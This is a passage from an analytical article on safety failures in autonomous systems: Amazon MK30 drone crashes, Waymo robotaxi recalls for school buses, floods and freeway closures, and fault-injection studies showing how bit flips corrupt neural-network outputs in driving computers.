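No part had to break for this to happen. The motors responded correctly to their command, which would have been the right one if the drones had been on the ground. The update had introduced the same systematic fault in both drones. The timing also points to a shared cause. If false touchdowns happened independently on one flight in 1,000, two drones flown in a row would both have one in only about one in a million pairs of flights.

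The first drone had flown out and made its delivery without shutting down, so the update alone was not enough to cause a shutdown. Either the false echo appeared only on the way back, or the software checked for a touchdown only during the landing sequence.

### Was it raining?

Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain, and that the NTSB said the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain. FLYING says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's copy of the record lists visual meteorological conditions, meaning visibility and distance from cloud were good enough to fly by sight. Light rain can fall in such conditions, so this entry doesn't establish whether it was raining.

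Both accounts could be true if a light shower missed the weather station used for the final report, though that is a guess. The NTSB's statement of probable cause cites the update but not rain. It therefore seems safest to treat the update as the established cause and rain as a likely but unconfirmed trigger.

Whether there was rain affects what Amazon needed to fix. Amazon had designed the MK30 to fly in light rain, so tests of the update should have covered rain. If there was no rain, something else can produce the same false reading.

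Amazon paused deliveries on 17 January 2025 and told GeekWire that the Pendleton crashes were "not the primary reason". It later said that dust around its Phoenix-area base could, in "extremely rare cases", lead to inaccurate altitude data. Rain and dust both put small reflecting particles between the lidar and the ground, so they may have triggered the same weakness. The FAA approved Amazon's changes, including some to altitude sensing, on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April. Approval doesn't prove that the weakness is gone, and some of the updates in Waymo's 2025 and 2026 recalls did not fix the defect.

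### The missing squat switches

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, which closed when the ground pushed them in. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the MK27's software accepted a landing when two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the MK30 lacked a backup sensor that might have prevented the crashes.

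Amazon called the report "misleading". Its spokesperson said it was irresponsible to assume replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that it used several sensor inputs so that a wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident.

If the voting rule was as Bloomberg described it, two open switches would have outvoted the false lidar reading, so Bloomberg's sources are probably right about these two crashes. What Amazon's reply implies depends on when it added the substitute inputs. If they were already working in December, they failed to prevent two shutdowns. If Amazon added them afterwards, the lidar had no effective check at the time. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* describes the inputs as protection against future crashes,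 which suggests they were added later.

As a possible reason for removing the switches, one source told Bloomberg that Amazon had designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens. The MK30 touches the ground only at its base or in an emergency, according to the FAA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025). Although the MK30 lands less often, it needs evidence throughout every flight that it is still in the air, and an open switch provides such evidence.

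Whoever approved removing the switches must have assumed that the remaining sensors, including the lidar as it then behaved, were reliable enough without them. The update then changed the lidar's behaviour without changing any parts, so a review of the parts list would have found nothing new. A review of the update could also have missed the problem if reviewers checked only whether altitude measurement had improved. To catch it, they had to ask which earlier hardware decisions depended on the lidar's old sensitivity. The car at Tempe had also lost a safeguard, because Uber's system disabled Volvo's automatic braking.

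### What a touchdown contact would add

The two fault trees below are the author's simplified reconstruction, not Amazon's. The first has no touchdown contact:

```
Motors stop in flight
└─ OR
   ├─ Power is lost (battery, wiring or motors)
   ├─ Lidar wrongly gives a height near zero
   └─ Software sends a wrong stop command for another reason
```

In the second, the software stops the motors only if a single independent contact is also closed:

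```
Motors stop in flight
└─ OR
   ├─ Power is lost (battery, wiring or motors)
   ├─ AND
   │  ├─ Lidar wrongly gives a height near zero
   │  └─ Contact is wrongly closed
   └─ Software sends a wrong stop command for another reason
```

The contact does not affect the power branch, where failures have caused accidents. DroneXL (2022) describes an FAA report on an earlier Amazon drone whose motors failed at 160 feet in June 2021. Another crashed in 2023 when its battery ran out. The contact also does not protect against a stop command that bypasses the landing logic.

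Suppose the lidar gives a false ground reading on one flight in 10,000, and the contact is wrongly closed on one in 1,000. If the lidar reading alone can stop the motors, they will stop by mistake on one flight in 10,000. Requiring the contact to be closed as well reduces this to one in 10 million, provided the two failures are independent.

These numbers are invented, and the update changed the lidar's rate of false readings. Suppose instead that every flight on the morning of the crashes was going to produce a false reading. Every drone without a contact would fall, but a drone with one would fall only if the contact was also stuck, which would happen on one flight in 1,000. The best argument for having a contact is that it would limit the damage even if everyone had badly misjudged the lidar.

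The MK27's two-out-of-three vote is weaker in one respect, because two stuck switches can outvote a correct lidar. With the same invented rates and independent failures, the probability of a false landing is

2 × 0.0001 × 0.001 + 0.001² = 0.0000012,

or about one in 830,000 flights. But the two switches are similar parts under the same drone, and mud or ice could jam both. If one switch failure in ten also affects the other switch, the probability that both are stuck is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. That is one flight in 10,000, no better than the lidar alone on an ordinary day. The vote would still have helped at Pendleton, where the lidar was the sensor that failed.

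A contact would also add new ways to fail. If it did not close after a landing on soft or uneven ground, the motors would keep running. That could tip the drone over or injure someone approaching it, and Bloomberg notes that the MK30's propellers are more exposed than the MK27's. Requiring both signals makes a false shutdown less likely but a missed landing more likely, since either sensor can prevent the shutdown. A contact that sticks closed is easier to handle, because the software can check after every take-off that the contact has opened.

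Touchdown sensing can also cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. On 4 June 2019, an experimental passenger drone built by Aurora Flight Sciences was landing at Manassas, Virginia. Its autopilot was designed to switch to "ground" mode if the squat switches closed or if it detected a sudden spike in acceleration. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* found that vibration in the airframe had exceeded the spike threshold, which engineers had based on earlier measurements. The autopilot reduced the motors to idle, and the aircraft dropped onto the runway.

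The Aurora aircraft carried a radar altimeter, but its landing logic did not use it in that test. At Manassas the software accepted a sign of contact without checking the height, while the software at Pendleton apparently relied on height alone. Requiring both a sign of contact and a height check would probably have prevented all three crashes.

### Two drones sent to the same pad

In early September 2024, three months before the shutdowns, Amazon was testing the MK30's response to a motor failure. Drone News Africa's *Amazon suspends delivery trials after drones crash* (2025) relays an FAA account that Bloomberg obtained. Operators launched one drone, had it make a mock delivery and triggered a planned motor failure. While it was flying to an alternate landing pad, they launched a second drone by mistake. The second drone's motor failed during the climb, as its test program specified, and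 it headed for the same pad.

A manager recognised the sound of the second motor failure and shouted an order to land that drone. Someone had to relay the order to the pilot, who was monitoring both aircraft, and it apparently came too late. The drones collided about 130 feet above the pad, and their wings locked together as they fell.

In this fault-injection test, both drones responded to the deliberate motor failures by diverting as intended. The published account mentions no software that reserved the pad for one aircraft. According to the FAA's noise document, the MK30 has "detect and avoid" technology. The published account does not explain whether this was active or, if it was, why it failed to keep the drones apart, so there is no basis for blaming perception.

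Amazon changed its procedures and training, which addresses the mistaken launch. But a sudden storm or a bad update could still make two drones divert at the same time without any operator error. An FMEA of a single drone would list flying to the alternate pad as a safe response to a motor failure, so an analyst would find the danger only by considering two drones responding in the same way.

### The cart and the crane

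On 21 February 2025, during the pause in deliveries, Amazon also tested its "safe contingent landing", in which a drone that meets an unexpected problem looks for a clear spot and lands. Staff placed a cart in the delivery area, then flew another drone above the hovering MK30. According to the NTSB final report, which Adam Report reprinted as *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025, at Pendleton UAS* (2025), the MK30 detected the other drone, descended and hit the cart. The MK30 came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

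Amazon reported no mechanical failure, and the NTSB named the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle as the probable cause. The MK30 may have failed to detect the cart, which would be a perception problem, or it may have detected the cart and descended anyway, which would be a problem with how the control software ranks threats. The unplanned climb is also unexplained. The software may not have registered the landing, which would be the reverse of the error in December.

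The most public accident came on 1 October 2025 in Tolleson, Arizona, where two MK30s on commercial flights hit the same crane nine minutes apart. The NTSB's factual records, available in NTSB Reports' *Tolleson, AZ* (2025), give the following times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the surrounding rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | A crew on a building site sets up a mobile crane |
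| 09:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves the base |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

The crane's operator estimated its height at about 197 feet. The drones' planned route was at about 200 feet, so even a drone that followed its route exactly would have had almost no clearance. The air was calm and visibility was 10 miles.

Amazon scanned for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and at about midday. A crane that went up just after the first scan could go unnoticed for about five hours. The average delay would be half that, just as a fault in a backup sensor that is tested at regular intervals goes undetected for half the interval on average.

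The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first one's data had stopped. A rule that closed a route whenever a drone on it stopped sending data could have prevented the second collision without any new sensor. The rule would have worked only if Amazon's staff could see in real time that the data had stopped, which the NTSB's records do not establish.

The second drone also descended from about 200 feet to 60 in the last four seconds of its data. According to FLYING, it is unclear whether this happened before the impact. A falling object needs about three seconds to cover that distance, and the last contact was about 160 feet beyond the crane, according to NTSB Reports, so the drone was probably falling after the collision. But the crane operator estimated that both drones hit at 150 to 165 feet, well below the planned route, so an attempt to descend out of the way cannot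 be ruled out.

In its factual records, the NTSB names no probable cause and reports no prior hardware failure. After an internal review, Amazon said it was confident there had been no issue with the drones or their technology, but it added visual inspections for cranes. WSVN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood* repeats that statement and quotes Amazon's claim that the MK30 has a "best-in-class perception system to detect and avoid obstacles". Both claims can be true only if Amazon never required the system to avoid a crane boom at cruising speed and relied on the scans instead. In that case, the drones had a functional insufficiency, and the crane was the triggering condition.

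### Cables

On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a delivery. It made a safe contingent landing, and the NTSB decided not to investigate. SlashGear's *Direct Delivery* reports that another MK30 hit the side of an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026. No cause has been published. On 20 November 2026, a third MK30 struck a fibre-optic cable after a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan. It lost a propeller, went out of control and landed on a neighbour's garage. Nobody was injured in any of the accidents.

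Amazon says the MK30 can avoid obstacles that are missing from satellite images, such as clotheslines. Clotheslines are about as thin as cables, but a descending drone approaches them from above. Both cables were in the path of a climbing drone, so the obvious thing to investigate is how well the MK30 detects thin objects overhead. WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* quotes Michael Healander, whose company helps to coordinate drone traffic. He said that some locations are not mapped well enough and suggested more detection on the aircraft itself.

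Such accidents may be rare per flight and still happen often. Amazon says it now delivers nearly 6,000 packages a day. At that rate, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 deliveries will happen about every 17 days.

### Pendleton as an "AI failure"

No published source shows that a learned component was at fault in any MK30 accident. The known causes at Pendleton are a lidar measurement, a change to the lidar's sensitivity and a rule for stopping the motors, none of which requires machine learning. The perception system may have contributed to the collisions with the cart, the crane and the cables, but neither Amazon nor the investigators have said which of its parts are learned, or whether any of them made an error.

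In the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *Amazon Drone Incident* attributes the Pendleton incident to "an AI malfunction". The page labels this summary as AI-generated. A second entry, *Amazon Halts Drone Deliveries After Crashes* (2025), classifies the event separately for each of 20 news articles about the pause and the crashes. It classifies the event as an AI incident for 17 articles, as an AI hazard for two and as neither for one. The usual reasoning is that the drones fly autonomously and are therefore AI systems, so any malfunction is an AI malfunction. For one article, the entry also counts "operator error in managing AI-controlled drones".

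The label is defensible if "AI" means any machine that flies itself, but it doesn't identify what went wrong. The OECD's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crash Causes Oregon Field Fire* (2022) applies it even to the 2021 motor failure, because Amazon's delivery program "likely involves AI systems". Anyone who used these entries to estimate how often learned components fail would wrongly count a motor failure and a lidar setting. They might also recommend more training data, which would not have prevented either problem.

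Older categories can also be misleading. The NTSB's findings on the February 2025 accident list "Aircraft control - Pilot" under personnel issues, but its narrative describes the drone detecting the other aircraft and descending, and does not mention a command from a pilot.

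## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs a far larger fleet than Cruise's 950 cars. In October 2025 NHTSA reported that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and had already driven more than 100 million. A fleet of that size regularly encounters situations that a test programme would seldom produce. When Waymo decides that its cars respond unsafely to one of these situations, it files a recall with NHTSA. Because Waymo owns the cars, a recall usually means updating their software or limiting where they may drive.

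Three NHTSA filings cover most of what is publicly known about these defects: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on school buses, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on flooded roads, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on closed freeways. In each, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, as Cruise had done.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Closed freeways |
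|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 10 December 2025 | 6 May 2026 | June 2026, amended 2 July |
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Behaviour | Car moves off while the bus still has its lights flashing or stop arm out | Car slows but drives into water that may be too deep | Car enters a construction zone and drives through at speed |
| Trigger | A stopped bus that the software thinks the car is blocking | A flooded lane on a faster road | Ramp closure signs, or cones closing a lane |
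| Explanation | New predictions set off a rule against blocking priority vehicles | None beyond the behaviour itself | Too much priority for avoiding other hazards, failure to recognise the zone, or both |
| Interim measure | None listed | Limits based on weather and maps, from 20 April | Freeway driving restricted in April and again in May |
| Remedy | Software update, 5 to 17 November 2025 | Still in development | Software update, 16 to 29 June 2026 |

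The form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank all three times, so the explanations above come from other parts of the filings.

### A new prediction method and an old rule

Waymo's cars already had features to stop them blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, when Waymo released software in August 2025 with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. Using these predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path, although children might still be crossing.

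An engineer testing only the new predictions might have found them more accurate on average, and one reviewing only the old features would have found nothing new. The lidar update on Amazon's drones caused the same kind of problem by changing a measurement that an existing landing rule depended on. To catch such a fault before release, engineers have to list every rule that acts on the changed output and retest them all, including in situations unrelated to the reason for the change.

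The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company knew of 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. This rate is a poor measure of the hazard because few of those miles involved a stopped school bus. A rate per stopped bus encountered would be more useful, but the filing does not give the number of encounters.

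### A remote assistant answers "No"

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo had finished installing the update, one of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, apparently for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, in daylight and clear weather. The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

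Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause or explained why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

The human backup at Tempe failed to correct a machine's error, whereas in Austin the car had already stopped and a remote assistant's answer led it to drive on. A fault tree that puts remote staff only behind an AND gate, as a check on the software's mistakes, omits this second route to the hazard. Suppose a car requests help at one in five stopped buses, and assistants wrongly clear it to go in one of every 200 requests. Those errors alone would produce a violation at one bus in 1,000, even if the car made no mistakes at the buses it handled without help.

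After the San Francisco accident, Koopman argued that a car that may have hit someone should need a remote assistant's approval before moving. That would still be better than moving without asking. But if an assistant's wrong answer can override the car's correct decision to stop, the designers need a further check, such as having the car reject a "No" from the assistant while its own cameras still detect flashing lights. With that check, more cars would get stuck behind buses with faulty lights.

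### Violations after the remedy date

The first complaints that the update had failed were inconclusive. In a letter quoted by School Bus Fleet, Austin's school district wrote that five violations had occurred after Waymo's reassurance on 5 November 2025. But Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may have been running the old software.

NHTSA's later evidence is stronger. On 6 November 2026 it opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether a remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" occurred after the remedy date. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's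 document. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

The update may have reduced the rate of violations even though most of them came after the remedy date. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before that date, and even if violations stopped in mid-March, the period afterwards was about 17 weeks. If there were ten violations in the first period and 12 in the second, for example, most would have come after the remedy although the weekly rate had fallen by more than a third. The count does show that the update didn't end the hazard.

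Safety analyses often assume exactly that. Once engineers have corrected a fault, they delete its branch from the fault tree, or enter zero. A more careful calculation would be

rate after the fix = (1 − e) × rate from the known cause + rate from other causes + rate from new faults,

where e is the share of the known cause's events that the fix prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars pass ten buses a month, eight because of the priority rule and two for other reasons. An update that is 90% effective and introduces a new fault worth 0.5 events a month leaves 0.8 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.3. An analyst who took the priority rule for the only cause and the update for a complete cure would have entered zero.

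Waymo's validation could have missed the second and third terms even if it was sound, because engineers testing a fix tend to concentrate on the behaviour they have just diagnosed. Waymo can measure those terms only through further encounters. To show with 95% confidence that a car passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, all with the new software. Until then, the branch should stay in the tree with a cautious estimate of e.

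### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away but nobody was injured.

The car detected the water, so its perception worked at least partly. Waymo does not state how far away the water was when the car detected it. Braking from 40 mph at 0.4 g on a wet road takes about 41 metres, so the car could not have stopped in time if the water was closer than that. Depth is harder to judge than presence, because a camera image shows the surface of muddy water but not the road beneath. Waymo's phrase "potentially untraversable" suggests that the software was uncertain about the depth.

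The driving policy then had to choose a response to that uncertainty. Most water on roads is shallow, and a car that stops dead for every puddle on a fast road may be hit from behind. Slowing down is a sensible compromise for shallow water, where the main danger is aquaplaning, in which tyres moving at speed ride up on a film of water. In deep water the danger is different:

maximum tyre force = friction coefficient × (weight − buoyancy).

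A 2,200 kg car with a flat, watertight underside of 8 square metres displaces 1.6 cubic metres of water when the water reaches 20 cm above the underside. The water then supports 1,600 kg of the car, and only 600 kg still presses on the tyres. This leaves just over a quarter of the normal grip for braking, steering and resisting the current. At 27.5 cm the car floats. The calculation doesn't include speed, so a slower car loses its grip at the same depth.

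Once that happens, the car may not stop even if the software sends the correct brake command and the brakes work properly. A brake engineer would find no failure, and a software engineer who assumed that braking always slows the car would find no error either. Stopping, the usual minimal risk condition, is also no longer safe in moving water. Analysts therefore have to treat the edge of the water as the last point at which the car can act, and decide how much uncertainty in the software's depth estimate is acceptable before the car goes further.

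As an interim measure, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. In the earlier conversion formula, this lowers the number of encounters per hour but not the chance of a wrong response at each encounter. It also depends on predicting where water will collect. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May, after the limits were in place, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. The limits evidently did not keep the cars out of floods, though the streets may have been slower ones that the limits did not cover.

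Waymo had no final remedy when it filed. NHTSA told it to describe one in an amended report.

### Closed freeways

The June recall covered at least 13 incidents. In six of them, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. In the other seven, on 18 May, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

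Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so counting 13 independent failures would overstate the evidence about closures in general. Counting three separate days is closer to the right measure. The clustering also suggests that, as at Tolleson, closing a route to the whole fleet after the first failure would help even without better perception.

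Waymo said that its software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first is a problem of driving policy and the second of perception, and Waymo's wording does not show how many incidents involved each. The update addressed both problems. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which limits the harm from either problem. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help.

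Waymo resumed freeway driving from 25 June, but the incursions started again. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper article on Waymo's later filings, reports that eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off work area on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

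That makes 11 incidents in about six weeks, compared with 13 in a little over five weeks in spring. Without the freeway miles driven in each period, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the June update reduced the rate. The three incidents on 9 November are more informative. When perception is in doubt, restricting the operating domain looks dependable only if the restriction also covers closures that the company may not know about in advance.

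On 19 November Waymo filed a second recall for closed lanes, with the remedy still in development, and another for intersections where police direct traffic. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Tiền Phong reports that a collision in May led to the police recall. A car stopped for an officer's signal, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the way ahead looked clear, the car set off and hit another vehicle. The detector had read the signal correctly, but the software stopped obeying it once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software had made a related error in Tempe when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

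### What the records leave out

None of the three main filings states whether a learned component or written rules were at fault. The new prediction method in the school-bus case may well have been learned, as Cruise's was, and the rule about priority vehicles sounds like something an engineer wrote, but both are guesses. NHTSA lists the freeway defect under self-driving "software", which covers both learned components and written rules. The recalls therefore don't show what share of hazards comes from machine learning.

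Companies testing self-driving cars in California reported disengagements, when the automated system gave up control or the test driver took over. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) sorted 5,328 disengagements by cause, from 144 cars that had driven 1,116,605 miles. They attributed 64% to machine-learning systems for perception, decision and control. The figure is now mainly of historical interest because it describes test cars that disengaged about every 210 miles, relies on the companies' own descriptions of what went wrong, and includes takeovers by test drivers, which can't happen in a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat.

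The main public data are recalls, investigations, traffic citations and the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) calculated from federal data that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. This is compatible with repeated recalls, because hazards such as passing a school bus or entering a closed lane seldom cause a crash and can recur many times before they do.

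*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that reliability claims based on coarse records can be dangerously optimistic, even when the analyst tries to use the records conservatively. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Their example log has 50,000 decisions with four errors, two of them needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would record four failures without distinguishing between the two types.

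Hardware faults hardly appear in these recalls. If a lidar fails and the car detects the fault, pulls over and waits for a technician, there is no crash, citation or recall. If the underlying car had defective brakes or a defective battery, its manufacturer would normally issue the recall. The absence of broken parts from Waymo's filings is therefore not evidence that parts seldom break, or that the software always handles the failure when they do. To find out, researchers would need either the fleet's maintenance and diagnostic logs, which Waymo does not publish, or experiments in which engineers cause the faults themselves.

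## Experiments that inject hardware faults into driving computers

In fault-injection experiments on driving computers, engineers usually flip bits, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Cosmic radiation or running memory at too low a voltage can also flip a bit without damaging the chip. The chip works normally again once something overwrites the bit, so a mechanic inspecting it after an accident would find nothing wrong.

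Many bit flips have no effect. Some make a program crash or freeze, which other equipment can detect. The most troublesome outcome is silent data corruption, in which the program keeps running and produces a wrong result without any alarm.

### From a flipped bit to a missing brake command

A neural network's learned weights are binary numbers in memory. In floating-point formats, each number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its size, and fraction bits that hold its digits:

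value = (−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − offset).

The weight 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2^(−1). Flipping one bit changes it as follows:

| Flipped bit | 32-bit format | 16-bit format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.75000006 | 0.7505 |
| Sign bit | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Top exponent bit | about 2.6 × 10^38 | 49,152 |

In the 16-bit format, the offset is 15 and the exponent bits of 0.75 are 01110, or 14. If the top bit flips, the exponent bits become 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 1.5 × 2^15. The 32-bit format has three more exponent bits, so the same flip produces a far larger number.

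Suppose the 16-bit weight belongs to a pedestrian detector. The network normally multiplies it by an input of 0.4 and adds the result, 0.3, to hundreds of similar products. After the exponent flip, the product is about 19,700 and dominates the sum. If the next layer gives this sum a weight of −0.01, the pedestrian score, which would otherwise have been perhaps 3, falls by almost 200. The detector reports no pedestrian, the planner treats the lane as clear, and the control software leaves the brake command at zero. A flip in the last fraction bit would have changed the product by only 0.0002.

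The network recalculates its activations (intermediate results) for each image, so an error in one normally disappears with the next image. At 10 images a second and 45 mph, the car travels 2 metres between images. A corrupted weight affects the processing of every image until the computer reloads that weight.

### How often a flip changes the answer

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) published an early set of estimates in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*. They simulated an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, running four image classifiers: ConvNet, a small network with ten classes, and the larger AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN, with 1,000 classes each. In each run, they flipped one bit in the arithmetic circuits or the buffers (small memories on the chip). They did not test faults in the control logic,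 the main processor, the main memory or the connections between them.

A fault counted as silent data corruption whenever it changed the network's top answer. In one example, the answer changed from a truck to a bird. The comparison was with the fault-free answer rather than the correct one, so a fault that replaced one wrong answer with another also counted.

With floating-point numbers, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the answer, and flips from 0 to 1 did so more often than flips from 1 to 0. Correct values in these networks cluster around zero, so a sign change causes a small error, while a flip that produces a huge value causes a large one. The error rate also depended heavily on the number format. For AlexNet, flips in the arithmetic circuits changed the answer 0.38% of the time with 32-bit floating-point numbers and 7.19% of the time with a fixed-point format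 that reached about two million in either direction. With a fixed-point format of the same length that reached only 32, the rate was about 0.03%. A designer can therefore reduce the danger by choosing a format with no more range than the network needs.

To turn these shares into failure rates, Li and colleagues used the formula

FIT = raw flip rate × memory size × probability that a flip changes the answer.

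The calculation used an assumed raw rate of 20.49 FIT (flips per billion hours) per megabit. The accelerator's largest buffer holds about 6.1 megabits, so it would have 125 flips per billion hours. With ConvNet, 69.7% of flips in that buffer changed the network's answer, which gives 87 changed answers per billion hours. With AlexNet, only 0.16% did, which gives 0.2 per billion hours.

The total for all the buffers is about 157 FIT for ConvNet and between 2.8 and 3.9 FIT for each of the other three networks. Li and colleagues compare their estimates with a target of less than 10 FIT, which they take from ISO 26262, for the whole chip that contains the accelerator. They conclude that an unprotected accelerator can exceed the standard by orders of magnitude. In their buffer figures, only ConvNet exceeds 10 FIT, and its ten classes don't include people. Each of the larger networks would still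 use about a third of the allowance for a small part of the chip.

AlexNet's result below the target depends on an unexplained detail. The paper lists 1,344 processing elements, each with a 3.52-kilobyte weight buffer, but its FIT figures match a calculation with only 168. With all 1,344, the same formula gives 24 FIT for AlexNet's weight buffers instead of 3, which would put AlexNet above the target too.

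Li and colleagues also tested a low-overhead run-time monitor. It records the normal range of values in each layer and raises an alarm when a value falls more than 10% outside that range. The monitor caught about 92% of the bit flips that changed the answer. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, it would cut the accelerator's estimated failure rate from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT.

The four networks are now mainly of historical interest, but later results are similar. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), collects estimates for about a dozen networks. Between 0.1% and 1.6% of injected faults changed the output, and two networks made for driving were at the low end. The studies used different fault models and number formats, so the ranking of individual networks means little. The retrospective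 also describes Ranger, a later method that forces out-of-range values back into range instead of only raising an alarm. Ranger made eight networks between 3 and 50 times more resilient.

### Searching for the dangerous faults

A wrong answer about one image may not affect how a car drives, so Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two complete driving systems in simulated traffic, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. They first injected 2,400 random bit flips into the graphics processor running DriveAV. About 1.9% of the flips silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and 7.35% made the software crash or freeze. None created a hazard, which they defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle or leaving the lane. The true hazard rate could still be as high as one in 800 flips, at 95% confidence.

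To find dangerous faults faster, they defined a safety margin:

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. The search had four steps:

1. Run each driving scenario without faults and record the software's variables.
2. Train a Bayesian network, a model of how each variable's probabilities depend on other variables, using runs with and without faults.
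3. For each moment and each possible fault, set the corrupted variable to its false value and have the model predict the car's next speed, heading and position.
4. Calculate δ from the prediction, and simulate only those faults that the model expects to be critical.

Any of 41 false outputs, such as full throttle or a deleted obstacle, could be injected at 2,400 moments in each of three Apollo scenarios, giving 295,200 possible faults. Simulating all the faults for a single scenario would have taken 615 days. The model picked out 561 faults in less than four hours, and simulating them took another 54 hours. Of the 561, 460 (82%) did create a hazard, and 95% of these hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian.

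Jha and colleagues contrast this with 5,000 random injections, which found no hazards. The 460 hazardous faults are one in about 640 of the full list, so 5,000 random picks from that list should have included about eight. But the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the random injections included bit flips in the graphics processor and faults in DriveAV, while the Bayesian search wrote false values directly into Apollo's variables. The results don't show how often a real bit flip would produce one of those values.

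### Why most faults do no harm

The 460 hazardous faults occurred at 68 of the 7,200 simulated moments. The search found none in the scenario with no vehicle ahead or behind in the car's lane. In the other two scenarios, the hazardous faults clustered at moments when the car had just registered a pedestrian or begun to brake, and in bends with no vehicle ahead to follow. At most other moments, the rest of the system or the surrounding traffic masked the same false value, so it had no dangerous effect.

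Masking starts inside the network, because many networks replace negative values with zero and keep only the largest value in each small group. These operations discard most corrupted values along with correct ones. Li and colleagues found that they stopped 84% of errors from reaching AlexNet's last layer.

The rest of the driving system can then still compensate for an error. New sensor data arrived 7.5 times a second in Jha and colleagues' simulations, and a tracker can retain a pedestrian whom the detector misses once. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, can compensate for an error in one of them. DriveAV had a separate network that detected free road, so it could avoid an obstacle that its object detector had lost.

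The controller smooths sudden jumps in its commands and can correct their effects afterwards. In one DriveAV run, 30 consecutive false throttle values sped the car up, and it recovered by braking. In an Apollo run, 30 consecutive false values came when the car had too little time left to stop.

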